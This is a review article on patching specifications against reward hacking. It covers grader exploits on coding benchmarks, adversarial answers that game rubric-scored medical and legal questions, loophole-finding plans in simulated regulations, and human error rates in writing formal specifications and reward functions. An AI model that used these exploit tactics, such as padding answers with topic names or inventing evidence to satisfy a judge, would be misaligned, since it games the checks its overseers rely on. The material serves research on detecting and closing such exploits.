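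Wang and colleagues' loop has no step to confirm that honest solutions still pass, and they don't report legitimate solve rates. Given what happened when Zeng and colleagues dropped their checks, the zeros on WebArena and OSWorld could be partly due to over-restriction. BenchJack's exploits may also be harder than anything a model would attempt during a normal test, so its percentages don't measure how often agents cheat.

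### Errors by model judges

No one seems to have repeated either study exactly, but *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) checked similar methods by running the code instead of relying on a model's judgment. In 49 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Rajan counted a solution as an exploit only if it passed the tests and behaved differently from the reference solution.

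Attackers sometimes solved the task by accident. When the attacking model hadn't seen the reference solution, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" matched it. A judge that missed this would overstate the attack success rate and might lead the repairing model to forbid the correct answer. Zeng and colleagues rely on a model to decide which successful attacks are exploits, so their percentages could contain such errors. But they used the same judge for every version of the graders, so its errors probably don't explain the large fall in attack success between versions.

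Judging whether a patch worked was even harder. Rajan had a model write new tests to block known exploits, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result rejected the reference solution. Even with such tests filtered out, a judge model's finding that a test blocked an exploit was wrong in 16 of the 42 cases that could be checked by running the code. In a run without the filter, the judge classified 7 of 8 exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the code confirmed only one. The sample is small, but it supports Zeng and colleagues' decision to attack each patched grader again and run stored solutions through it.

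Rajan also found that results depend heavily on the attacking model. Claude Sonnet 4 exploited 22.4 percent of the 49 tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8 percent. Zeng and colleagues gave Opus 5 only three attempts per task under each condition, so a fourth attempt or a better model might succeed on a task that Opus 5 failed to exploit.

Careful repair by people doesn't remove every exploit either. Engineers spent 404 hours on a new version of SWE-bench Pro and repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. Sonnet 5.5 still exploited 23 of 100 sampled tasks when given two attempts at each, one where it could see the tests and one where it couldn't. The same approach found exploits in only 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, both when the grader was visible. This rate is much lower than those Zeng and colleagues found, but they chose tasks that Luna could exploit and used a different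 attacker.

### Training against patched graders

Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues trained a model with the graders they had patched. Training is a harder test than a few attacks because a model may make very many attempts and learns to repeat whatever earns a reward. It could therefore find and learn to use an exploit that an attacker would rarely find in three tries.

Three reports that developers published in late 2026 offer some evidence about patching. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on the model of the same name, describes a patching loop for coding tasks. Many of the exploits involved finding a published solution, so the developers removed leftover files, deleted later versions from the project's history and blocked network access. New searches repeatedly exposed weaknesses, and the developers kept patching until their attacking agent found no exploit in any environment.

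Besides patching the graders, the developers kept auditing during training and gave zero reward to any attempt that another model confirmed as an exploit. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar combination, with grading in a separate environment and a model that checks passing work for exploits. Neither report compares its results with training on unpatched graders, so we can't tell how much the patches contributed.

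*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes another system whose developers also audited their training tasks in advance, but still made 305 fixes across 114 collections of code during training. Some fixes repaired broken tasks, and others closed leaks, such as feedback that revealed the names of hidden tests.

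## Experiments on patching grading rubrics and regulations

When a specification is written in ordinary language, someone has to interpret it to reach a verdict. In recent experiments on rubrics and regulations, a language model interprets the text, so the set S of allowed behaviors depends on both the model and the text. An exploit may work because a clause is missing or badly worded, or because the model misapplies a clear clause.

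Wei Dai and colleagues, who call their method Recursive Reward Improvement, studied rubrics for open-ended professional questions, most of them medical. One language model writes the questions and a rubric for each. Another, the *solver*, learns from the scores that its answers receive. Each criterion in a rubric carries between −10 and 10 points. Positive points reward useful content and negative points penalize errors. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and then, apart from a small adjustment for length,

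score = points for all criteria met ÷ total positive points available

One question is about how to weigh stroke risk against bleeding risk for an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat who keeps falling. An answer could score well on the original rubric even if it miscalculated the patient's stroke risk and recommended a reduced dose of a blood thinner without the test results that would justify it. After a patch added criteria for calculating the risk correctly and justifying the dose, the solver's score on the question fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

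### An exploit answer and an honest answer

Before the solver trains on a question, an adversary that can see the rubric writes a useless but high-scoring answer, and the same model writes an honest answer without the rubric. The adversary's instructions forbid it to supply anything it would have to know or work out, but it can still name the expected topics, repeat the question in other words and advise consulting a specialist. The exploit's lead is

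lead = score of the exploit answer − score of the honest answer

A rubric passes if the honest answer wins by more than 0.20 and scores between 0.15 and 0.92. The score range excludes rubrics that are nearly impossible or nearly trivial to satisfy.

If the rubric fails, a model rewrites the question and the rubric together, up to twice. The loop tests each rewrite on fresh exploit and honest answers, and adopts it only if the exploit answers' lead has shrunk. Rewriting the question is an unusual patch. If the correct answer is "no such threshold exists", for example, anyone can assert it without knowing any medicine, so the rewritten question can also ask for the evidence. That is acceptable for questions invented as training material, but a doctor who needs an answer can't swap the question for one that is easier to grade.

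A second repair process runs during training and uses the solver's own answers. A judge that can't see the rubric sorts the answers to each question into tiers of quality. If the highest-scoring answer falls outside the top tier, and some answer in the top tier scores at least 0.15 lower, the process records the first as an exploit and the second as an honest answer. A repairing model can then propose up to five new criteria, and the process keeps only those that favor the honest answer over the exploit.

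| New criterion | Exploit answer | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Must not meet it | Must meet it |
| Negative | Must meet it | Must not meet it |

One task was to write a teaching summary about injuries to the joint between the collarbone and breastbone. The exploit scored 1.00 and the honest answer 0.47, partly because an answer could earn credit for merely mentioning why a missed injury matters. The new criterion gave 6 points for reporting that about 30 percent of dislocations of one type press on structures in the chest. The original rubric had 19 positive points, so the exploit had earned about 19 and the honest answer about 9. With the new criterion, they earn 19 and 15 out of 25, or 0.76 and 0.60. The exploit still scores higher, but its lead falls from 0.53 to 0.16.

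This rule protects only the honest answer in the pair. An equally good summary that explained the danger without giving the 30 percent figure would now lose points. When Zhong and colleagues checked each of their KernelBench patches against a single reference solution, the patches had the same weakness.

### How often exploits returned, and how much they gained

In a run that trained a solver with 9 billion parameters, the loop processed 540 exploit cases on 287 questions and accepted 1,451 new criteria. The adversary attacked each rubric again after its first patch and found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84 percent). One round of patching rarely made a rubric safe, even from an adversary that wasn't allowed to use medical knowledge. But the patches did weaken the exploits, which outscored the honest answer by an average of 0.40 when the loop caught them. Each accepted criterion reduced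 that lead by an average of 0.23.

The rewrites before training had a larger measured effect. Across 2,796 questions, the exploit's mean lead over the honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01. The honest answer was ahead on 33 percent of them, up from 0.1 percent before the rewrites. It led by the required margin of 0.20 on only 22 percent, but Wei Dai and colleagues trained on all the questions anyway, because they considered each one better than its first version and wanted to keep the variety.

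The fall from 0.43 to 0.01 probably overstates the improvement. The loop adopted a rewrite only if the measured lead had shrunk, so the average was bound to fall. Some rewrites may have passed because the adversary happened to write a weak answer. Attacking the adopted rubrics again would give a fairer estimate.

The solver's performance is a more independent test. Wei Dai and colleagues used HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks with rubrics written by physicians.

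| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Model-written questions and rubrics, with fixed drafting instructions | 0.424 |
| Drafting instructions that improve during training, no adversary | 0.506 |
| The same, with the adversary and repairs | 0.533 |

The adversary and repairs added 0.027, about a third of what the improved drafting instructions alone had added. The 0.027 gain seems to come from comparing one training run of each kind, so it is modest evidence that patching helped the solver.

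### Why the rubrics failed

Wei Dai and colleagues collected 12,191 exploit cases from runs on medical, legal, financial and scientific tasks. A separate model assigned each case to a category. They set aside 44 cases, and the rest divided as follows.

| What went wrong | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The rubric doesn't penalize an error | 33% | A business report treats a whole market as one firm's revenue and beats a better report by 0.68 to 0.32. |
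| The wording is loose | 29% | Two equally good medical notes score 1.00 and 0.68 because one uses a synonym for the rubric's term. |
| Nothing, because the "honest" answer isn't better | 17% | The supposed exploit calculates a tax correctly, while the preferred answer uses a wrong threshold. |
| The rubric itself is wrong or too narrow | 14% | The rubric demands an outdated tax rate, so an answer with the current rate loses points. |
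| The judge can't check the evidence | 6% | Invented studies score 0.69, while an honest statement that no trials exist scores 0.14. |
| The rubric leaves out something essential | 1% | A correct but minimal answer earns full marks. |

Unpenalized errors are the largest category, and they are hard to patch because it is easier to list what an answer should contain than everything that could be wrong with it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that 90.2 percent of the weight in a sample of rubrics rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6 percent went to correctness or to avoiding something undesirable. They trained a medical model on similar rubrics with an accurate judge. Three leading models, when given the rubrics, preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions. Without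 the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate.

This matters for Wei Dai and colleagues' patches because 1,175 of the 1,451 accepted criteria were positive. They explain that a repair usually requires the correct statement in place of the wrong one. That helps if the solver replaces the error, but an answer can also contain the correct statement and a different error. The same issue limits what the HealthBench Professional scores can prove, since those scores also come from a model applying rubrics.

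The 17 percent of cases with no real failure are a risk for any loop that patches whatever its judge flags. The judge that couldn't see the rubric tended to prefer longer or tidier answers, and it couldn't verify laws or arithmetic. The loop might then change a rubric that had ranked the answers sensibly. We don't know how often this happened, because the repairing model received only the cases with the largest disagreements, while the 17 percent is a share of all cases. On the legal and financial tasks, the share of false alarms rose from 19 percent in the first half of training to 30 percent in the second. Wei Dai and colleagues suggest verifying each flagged exploit before repairing it, and stopping when the remaining pairs are equally good.

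In the 44 cases set aside, an answer exploited an earlier patch by collecting points from criteria that the patch had left in the rubric. A positive criterion adds a new way to earn points, as the household robot's bonus for vacuuming did. The 44 cases are only 0.4 percent of the total, but many of the other cases involved rubrics not yet patched, so the rate among patched rubrics must be higher. The count also leaves out patches that penalize good answers.

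### Rules for drafting better criteria

The loop repairs individual rubrics and also keeps a memo of known exploits, which it gives to the model that writes new rubrics. An automatic procedure revised the memo over 17 versions and withdrew those that reduced the exploit's lead only by making the rubrics easier.

The final memo bans verbs such as "mentions", "discusses" and "considers", because an answer can satisfy a criterion that uses them just by naming a topic. Each criterion should be a specific claim that is true or false, with a checkable detail such as a threshold or a time limit. It should also state both sides of a relationship, for example a test result and what the doctor should do about it. A criterion might require the level of kidney function below which a patient must stop taking a particular drug, rather than reward an answer that "discusses kidney function". Penalties should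 name concrete false claims or unsafe actions.

These rules block a whole class of exploits before any of them appears, just as the coffee robot's owner could have required a full cup at the desk from the start. But they may encourage another kind of exploit, because a criterion that requires specific evidence also rewards made-up evidence unless the judge can check it. The adversary can't reveal this weakness before training, because it is also instructed not to invent anything. The problem persisted on the medical tasks, where unverifiable evidence accounted for 9 percent of exploit cases in the first half of training and 11 percent in the second.

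Better wording also can't fix a judge that misapplies it. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often three stronger judges all disagreed when the judge used in training found that a model had newly met a criterion. During training, that rate rose from 39 to 65 percent with a weak medical judge and stayed between 15 and 21 percent with a better one. Both judges made similar mistakes, such as giving full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion.

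### A rubric loop that settles down

Another rubric-patching loop seems to run out of exploits much sooner. In *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an attacking model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. A judge that can't see the rubric must confirm the defect. The repaired rubric must then give the answer a lower score, and a reviewing model must approve the changes. The loop ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted repair.

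More than half of the questions reached that second stopping point. Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Averaged over nine test sets, the original rubrics ranked 70.1 percent of the pairs correctly, and the repaired ones ranked 77.1 percent. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds, and Yang and colleagues attribute the later plateau to fewer successful attacks. On one group of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so the repairs mostly improved existing criteria instead of adding new ones.

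The two loops define success differently, which could explain why this result seems inconsistent with the 84 percent re-exploitation rate. Yang and colleagues' attacker needs full marks, while Wei Dai and colleagues' adversary wins unless the honest answer beats it by a clear margin. An exploit that scores 0.80 against an honest answer's 0.90 would succeed only by the second standard. A round without an accepted repair can also mean that an exploit remained and the repairing model failed to fix it.

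Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker that only describes possible defects, without writing an answer that contains them. The repaired rubrics then ranked 71.7 percent of pairs correctly. On one set of difficult chat questions, they ranked only 69.1 percent correctly, compared with 74.7 percent for the original rubrics. Yang and colleagues suspect that the repairs penalized valid answers. Patching without a concrete counterexample can therefore make a specification worse.

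### Simulated regulations

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) applies a patching loop to regulations. Its collection, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated settings. Thirty-two reproduce real rules that people exploited, with the later amendments removed. Twenty have loopholes the researchers planted, and another twenty move those loopholes to invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

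In each setting, a language model plays someone subject to the rules. In the airline setting, for example, a traveler earns one point for every dollar saved on a ticket and 50 points for arriving. The model sees the rules, the scoring and all patches so far, but it is not told to look for loopholes. One round of training works as follows.

1. The model writes six plans in ordinary language.
2. A second model, the *simulator*, matches each plan to a fixed list of actions, works out their consequences from a written description, and calculates a score. The first model never sees the list or the description.
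3. A plan that violates a patch earns no reward. The others earn more if they rank highly among the six or beat the best score so far.
4. Training makes the better-rewarded kinds of plan more likely, and the system turns each successful exploit into a new patch.

After ten rounds, the plans had exploited the loopholes behind 61.25 percent of the real amendments. In the airline setting, one plan matched nine of the ten amendments. Its recommendations included "hidden city" tickets, where a traveler books a cheaper flight to a more distant city and gets off at the connection. It advised carrying only hand luggage, since checked bags would continue to the final stop.

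Training accounted for only part of this result. An untrained model that wrote the same number of plans without seeing any patches found 53.75 percent. On the invented worlds it found 60.6 percent, more than the trained model's 52.1 percent. The model could apparently already think of many loopholes, and it may have read about some of the real ones.

### Larger penalties and longer runs

Liu and colleagues also tested whether harsher penalties would discourage exploits. They multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by factors from 0 to 20. In a social media setting, for example, the normal penalty for losing an account is 100 points, and the highest factor raised it to 2,000. With higher penalties, the model took longer to find its first loophole but eventually found about the same share of them.

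A likely reason is that these penalties apply to bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, and a plan that stays within the rules can avoid those outcomes however large the penalties are. The result is therefore weak evidence about penalties on the exploit itself, like those in Yudkowsky's story about heroin.

To find out whether loopholes run out, Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five of the settings.

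| Setting | Distinct loopholes found | Patches added | Training step with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |

The runs kept finding new loopholes, but scores mostly leveled off early. The airline and credit card runs reached their best scores almost immediately, although the purchasing run took half of its 100 rounds. Most of the later loopholes therefore did not raise the best score.

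In every setting except airline tickets, no plans passed in the last round. If passing means complying with all the patches, as seems likely, the patches had finally blocked everything the model tried in those settings. But they may also have blocked honest plans. Liu and colleagues' loop doesn't check the patched rules against a set of honest plans they must still allow, so successful patches and overly strict ones would produce the same result.

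### Patches that changed the wording but not the mechanism

Liu and colleagues noticed that many of the automatic patches restricted the visible terms that earned points without changing the underlying mechanism. In the credit card and drug patent settings, later plans followed the wording of the patches while exploiting the same weakness. For example, if a patch forbade customers to cancel a credit card right after collecting its sign-up bonus, they could leave the card unused and still collect the bonus. This is close to what Yudkowsky predicts, though Liu and colleagues did not measure how many patches were affected.

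Other patches did address the mechanism. The drug patent setting uses American rules under which the maker of a brand-name drug could delay a generic competitor for 30 months by suing over a patent, and then obtain further delays. The first automatic patch allowed only one such delay, as Congress did in 2003. The next patches restricted deals that delay a generic drug, including those in which the brand-name company pays its competitor to wait. The US Supreme Court opened such payments to antitrust challenges in 2013. Later patches dealt with practices that Congress had discussed but not restricted by 2026, such as switching patients to a slightly different version of a drug before the generic arrives.

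The match is striking, but it is a single example. Liu and colleagues caution that the search is guided by rewards and needn't follow history. The models may also have read about these reforms and proposals during their original training. Even in this setting, the search kept finding loopholes in the 100-round run.

### Why exploits can multiply while patching works

New exploits kept appearing in Wei Dai and colleagues' rubrics and in Liu and colleagues' regulations, as they did in most of the patched test programs. Wei Dai and colleagues measure how much an exploit gains over honest work, while Liu and colleagues count the exploits the model finds, and that count can rise even as the gain falls.

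The household robot that hid dirt is a simple example. Each of the first three patches led it to a new exploit, a re-exploitation rate of 100 percent. Yet the exploit's scoring advantage over vacuuming fell from 4 points to 3 to 2 to 1, and after the fourth patch the robot vacuumed. It would have done so even if the specification had still allowed a dozen slower ways to hide dirt. An optimizer that takes the highest-scoring option stops cheating once honest work scores highest, which can happen long before every exploit is blocked.

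By this standard, Wei Dai and colleagues' repairs were only partly successful. They brought the average scores of the exploit and the honest answer roughly level, but the honest answer scored higher on only a third of the questions. The standard can't be applied to SocioHack, which has no honest plan to compare with the exploits. SocioHack's reward rule also encourages the model to keep searching, because it ranks the six plans in each round against each other, so the best one earns a high reward even if it gains almost nothing in the simulation.

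### How far to trust the simulated results

Liu and colleagues asked people to check both models that produced their results. The first, which classifies whether a plan exploits the loophole that a real amendment closed, agreed with the human verdict on 93 of 100 pairs. This task is hard for people too, since the first two reviewers agreed with each other on only 83 pairs. The second model, the simulator, was less reliable at interpreting plans. Both reviewers accepted its interpretation of 34 of the 46 plans for which it recorded any actions.

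The model might also have learned to exploit the simulator instead of the regulations. To test this, Liu and colleagues showed it pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 53.7 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. They take this as evidence that its plans weren't written to exploit the simulator. But training could make a model write plans that score well in the simulator even if the model can't identify them when asked.

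None of these checks shows that the plans would work in real life, where an airline might notice a strange booking or a court might reject a company's reading of the rules. Liu and colleagues therefore present their results as evidence of how exploitation can arise, not as an estimate of the damage it would do. When they asked the model to review the loopholes it had found, it classified only 37 percent of them as exploits. A loop that relied on that model to judge its own plans would leave most of them unpatched.

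## Studies of the errors people make when they write and fix specifications

Language models wrote most of the patches in the experiments on graders, rubrics and regulations. Critics argue that when people write patches, each clause is another chance to make a mistake, so errors should build up as the specification grows. How serious this is depends on how often people get a clause wrong and what kind of mistake they make.

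A patch can go wrong in three ways. It can leave the exploit open, because it doesn't forbid what its author thinks it forbids. It can forbid behavior the author wanted. It can also open a new exploit if it rewrites an existing clause, though not if it only adds a new clause with ∧.

### How errors would add up

Suppose each clause has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all 15 clauses of a specification are right is

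0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21

Almost four in five such specifications would contain an error, even though their authors get nine clauses in ten right.

This calculation leaves out later repairs. Suppose instead that the author keeps going until no exploits remain, and that each repair closes one exploit and opens r new ones on average. Closing the first N exploits opens rN more, closing those opens r²N, and so on. If r is less than 1, the expected number of repairs is

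N + rN + r²N + … = N / (1 − r)

If each repair closes one exploit and opens r new ones on average, an author who starts with 20 exploits needs an average of 25 repairs when r is 0.2 and 40 when r is 0.5. When r is 1, repairs open as many exploits as they close, and the expected number of repairs is infinite.

Some repairs also fail to close the exploit they were meant for. If this happens with probability q, the expected number of repairs becomes N / (1 − q − r). With q = 0.1 and r = 0.2, 20 exploits take about 29 repairs. Errors would keep patching going forever only if q + r were about 1 or more. Neither q nor r measures how much wanted behavior the patches forbid, which can build up even if both are zero.

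### Writing temporal logic

*Little Tricky Logic*, by Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, describes four surveys of people who had learned temporal logic. The first, of 90 students, identified questions that caused mistakes. The other three used the best of these questions, with some changes, to survey 57 students, 29 researchers and 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
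|---|---|---|---|
| Turn an English sentence into a formula | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |
| Turn a formula into English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |

Writing formulas was much harder than reading them, and patching a formula requires writing. The most common mistake involved the operator G, which people usually left out. This mistake occurred in 57 of the 340 formulas that students wrote in these surveys and in 7 of the 58 that researchers wrote.

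The following mistakes involve X ("at the next step") and U. The formula "a U b" means that b eventually happens and a is true until then.

| Intended meaning | Formula written | Real meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The red light is on at exactly one step. | F (red ∧ X G ¬red) | The red light is on at some step and off forever after that. It may have flashed any number of times before. |
| Once a is true, b is true forever. | G (a → b) | b is true whenever a is true, but b can stop when a does. |
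| The red light stays on until it goes off. | (G red) U ¬red | The red light is off at the first step. |

A robot could exploit the first two formulas. If its owner wanted it to ring a doorbell exactly once, the first formula would let it ring the bell a hundred times, as long as it eventually stopped. People who write this formula seem to assume that F refers to the first time the light comes on. Fifteen students and two formal methods researchers made this mistake, which also appears in a published robotics paper. A correct version is F red ∧ G (red → X G ¬red), which also requires the light to stay off after any step at which it is on.

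The third formula forbids wanted behavior. G red means that the light stays on forever, so if the light is on at the start, it can never go off, which the formula also requires. Greenman and colleagues call the formula unsatisfiable, but a run that starts with the light off satisfies it.

Most of the common writing mistakes made formulas too permissive, so these surveys are mainly evidence about patches that leave an exploit open. If researchers got 28 percent of clauses wrong and the errors were independent, the chance of 15 correct clauses would be below 1 percent. But the surveys probably overstate the error rate for ordinary clauses, because they used questions that had already caused trouble. Some of the English was also ambiguous. "Blue will turn on" can mean that the light is on now or later, or that it must switch from off to on. 18 of the 57 students' answers fit a reasonable reading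 that the researchers hadn't intended. On the other hand, the sentences were short, and real specifications can be much more complicated.

### Checking a finished specification

People are also not very good at catching these mistakes by rereading the patch. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, using specifications in signal temporal logic, which adds numerical measurements and time limits to temporal logic.

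Each participant saw 30 positions from a game of capture the flag, each with a specification for the blue team's moves. They had to say whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some plan that satisfied it could lose, or no plan could satisfy it. They were right 45 percent of the time on average, compared with about 33 percent for random guessing.

Participants usually recognized a valid specification, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, they approved it anyway more often than not. This mistake matters most for patching, because a losing plan that satisfies the specification is an exploit. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped checking once they had found one winning plan. Translating the symbols into English made no measurable difference. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

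An adversary can help with this problem by finding the losing plan, so the author only has to recognize it. People seem to handle single cases better than whole specifications. When Greenman and colleagues asked the 57 students whether particular runs satisfied a formula, about 12 percent of the answers revealed a misconception.

The author still has to understand the counterexample, and raw output from a model checker can be hard to follow. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch, who reported difficulty with formal notation and with finding inconsistencies. Another 13 took part in a test that compared raw counterexamples with versions that named the violated requirement and highlighted the faulty steps. Most of them found the explained versions quicker and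 easier to understand. These are opinions about the researchers' own method, so they don't establish that better explanations lead to better patches.

### Revising reward functions

People who write reward functions usually revise them by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) collected researchers' accounts of how they had designed the rewards in eight publications on self-driving cars, and all eight described using trial and error.

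In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning design rewards for an agent. The task used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was supposed to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

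A simple answer would have worked, with 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. But 29 of the 30 added other rewards or penalties, and 16 submitted reward functions that failed for at least some positions of the food and water. One of the 16 chose these numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

With these rewards, the agent's best plan is to stay at the water and drink, which earns 0.3 points at most steps. If it went to find food, it might get thirsty on the way and lose points until it returned. Each number still looks reasonable, since it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty and worst to be both. Booth and colleagues attribute such mistakes mainly to experts ranking the situations from worst to best without working out how the rewards would add up over time.

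This resembles the third kind of patch error, because a reward meant to encourage progress gave the agent a new way to score without doing the task. Participants tried about four reward functions on average, and many kept editing after they had one that worked. Of the 22 participants who tried several and whose final version worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried a version that did much better than their final one with at least one standard algorithm. One expert's earlier version scored 138,092, while the final version scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

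The later version therefore isn't always better. But the participants were also trying to make the agent learn quickly, and they could change the algorithm as well as the rewards. The 53 percent failure rate applies to their final versions, so we can't tell from it whether each revision added or removed errors.

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) found that beginners often made specifications too strict. Fifteen people recruited online watched videos of simple robot tasks and wrote goals and rewards meant to produce the same behavior. They got 82 percent of the goals and 53 percent of the rewards wrong.

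One video showed a robot picking up a suitcase and putting it down somewhere else. People tended to include "the robot is holding the suitcase" in the goal, along with facts about where the suitcase should end up. The goal described only the end of the task, so no plan could achieve both. About three quarters of the participants with wrong goals had added incorrect facts, and very few had left any out. Another five people saw videos that also showed which facts had stopped being true, and they got only 27 percent of the goals wrong. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that much of the original error rate came from people listing facts that were no longer true at the end of the task.

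Recognizing the right behavior was easier, as in the logic surveys. Fifteen other people were given a goal or a reward function, and they picked the matching video from three options more than 90 percent of the time.

### Language models as authors

Language models make similar mistakes when they write temporal logic. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. One of its formulas required a system to set an output as soon as it entered a certain mode. The original requirement did not demand this, so a patch with the same kind of error would forbid acceptable behavior.

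Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, tested newer models on 5,900 English descriptions of randomly generated formulas. With no examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 68 percent correctly and GPT-5.5 63 percent. Accuracy fell as the formulas became longer and more deeply nested. Random formulas can be stranger than anything an engineer would ask for, so these rates may not apply to ordinary patches. But the trend suggests that adding a short, separate clause is safer than repeatedly rewriting one long formula.

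The English descriptions can be wrong too. Bayat and colleagues reviewed those that every model had failed to translate and rewrote 29 percent of all the paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by about 9 percentage points. Their system also turns each formula back into English and asks the user to confirm it. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) similarly has models explain which part of the requirement each part of a formula expresses. A user's approval may be weak evidence that a formula is correct, given how little an English translation helped the capture-the-flag players.

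People can do better with a model's help when they have a reliable way to check the result. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), seven master's students completed 42 tasks in Dafny, a language for writing programs with proofs, and succeeded more often with an AI tool. But each task came with tests that only a correct specification could pass. Someone patching a specification to match their own intent has no such tests unless they write them.

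### Software fixes that need fixing

None of these studies counts how many new faults each repair creates. Research on software does. Programmers also patch in response to concrete failures, but they repair programs rather than specifications.

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined fixes to four large operating systems, including Linux. At least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of the sampled fixes for faults found after release were themselves incorrect and affected users. For concurrency faults, which involve several processes running at once, the figure was 39 percent. An incorrect fix may fail to solve the original problem or create another, so these figures combine the first and third kinds of patch error.

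*An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) covers only regressions, which are faults that break something that used to work. Of 1,542 changes that fixed a regression, 60 (about 4 percent) caused another one. This is a minimum for r because it includes only new regressions that someone reported and the researchers could trace.

In one case, Linux crashed when a graphics driver tried to use memory entries that didn't exist. The fix limited the driver to valid entries but set the wrong limit for another chip. The fix for that caused a third fault, and resolving all three took 290 days. The driver's main developer wanted to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". Xiao and colleagues found 100 chains in which fixing one fault caused another. Of these, 95 contained two faults and five contained three. Faults in these chains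 took 2.4 times as long to fix, on average, as isolated ones.

The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes an estimate by Capers Jones, a software researcher, that about 7 percent of repairs introduce a new fault, and that the rate has exceeded 20 percent in very complex, poorly structured programs.

If each faulty fix leaves exactly one fault to repair, these rates can replace q + r in the earlier formula.

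| Evidence | Faulty fixes | Expected repairs for 20 faults |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, Linux regressions | 4% | 21 |
| Jones, typical programs | 7% | 22 |
| Yin and colleagues, operating systems | 15–24% | 23–26 |
| Yin and colleagues, concurrency faults | 39% | 33 |

Even at 47 percent, the students' error rate for writing formulas, patching would take only 38 repairs. On this evidence, faulty repairs add time and work to patching but don't make it endless. The comparison with software may be too optimistic, because an optimizer searches for exploits in a specification, whereas most software faults appear only when someone runs into them. A single bad clause could also open many exploits at once.

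### Why the errors aren't independent

The figure of 0.21 for 15 correct clauses assumes that a mistake in one clause doesn't make mistakes in others more likely. But Greenman and colleagues found that many errors came from misconceptions about the notation rather than slips. Nine of the 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud thought that "a U b" could be true even if b never happened. Someone who believes this will probably misuse U in every clause that contains it.

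When errors cluster in this way, more specifications have none. In an extreme case, one author in ten gets every clause wrong and the others get every clause right. The error rate per clause is still 10 percent, but 90 percent of the specifications are correct instead of 21 percent.

Errors could also become more likely as a specification grows, because each new clause has to fit with more existing ones. If the error rate is 10 percent for the first five clauses, 20 percent for the next five and 30 percent for the last five, the chance that all 15 are right falls to about 3 percent. The higher fault rate that Jones reports for complex programs supports the idea that errors increase with size. Unfamiliarity may also contribute, since Yin and colleagues found that 27 percent of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never worked on the files involved.

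### What a new search catches

An error in a patch need not remain in the final specification. If the patch leaves the exploit open or creates a new one, a good enough adversary will find it in the next round, and the author can patch the specification again.

A search for exploits doesn't detect when a specification forbids legitimate behavior, so it would miss the error in the coffee robot's G full. Automatic loops that didn't check for this kind of error lost many legitimate solutions. Over many rounds, the search removes errors that make the specification too permissive, but errors that make it too strict can accumulate unnoticed. If each of 15 patches independently has a 5 percent chance of forbidding something the author wanted, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 percent, even if the adversary finds every exploit.

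Greenman and colleagues also warn that if a system and its formula contain the same mistake, the system satisfies the formula and the checking tool finds no counterexample. Patching can fail in a similar way if the judge shares the author's misunderstanding and approves an exploit as a success.

No study seems to have measured people's errors over many rounds of patching a formal specification. He and Dragan came close. They had robotics experts design rewards over four rounds, but they were comparing ways to choose test situations and did not count faulty revisions. The logic surveys are good evidence that people often write the wrong clause on a first attempt without feedback. The software studies are the best available guide to how often a repair causes another fault, but they concern programs, so the value of r for people patching formulas is unknown.

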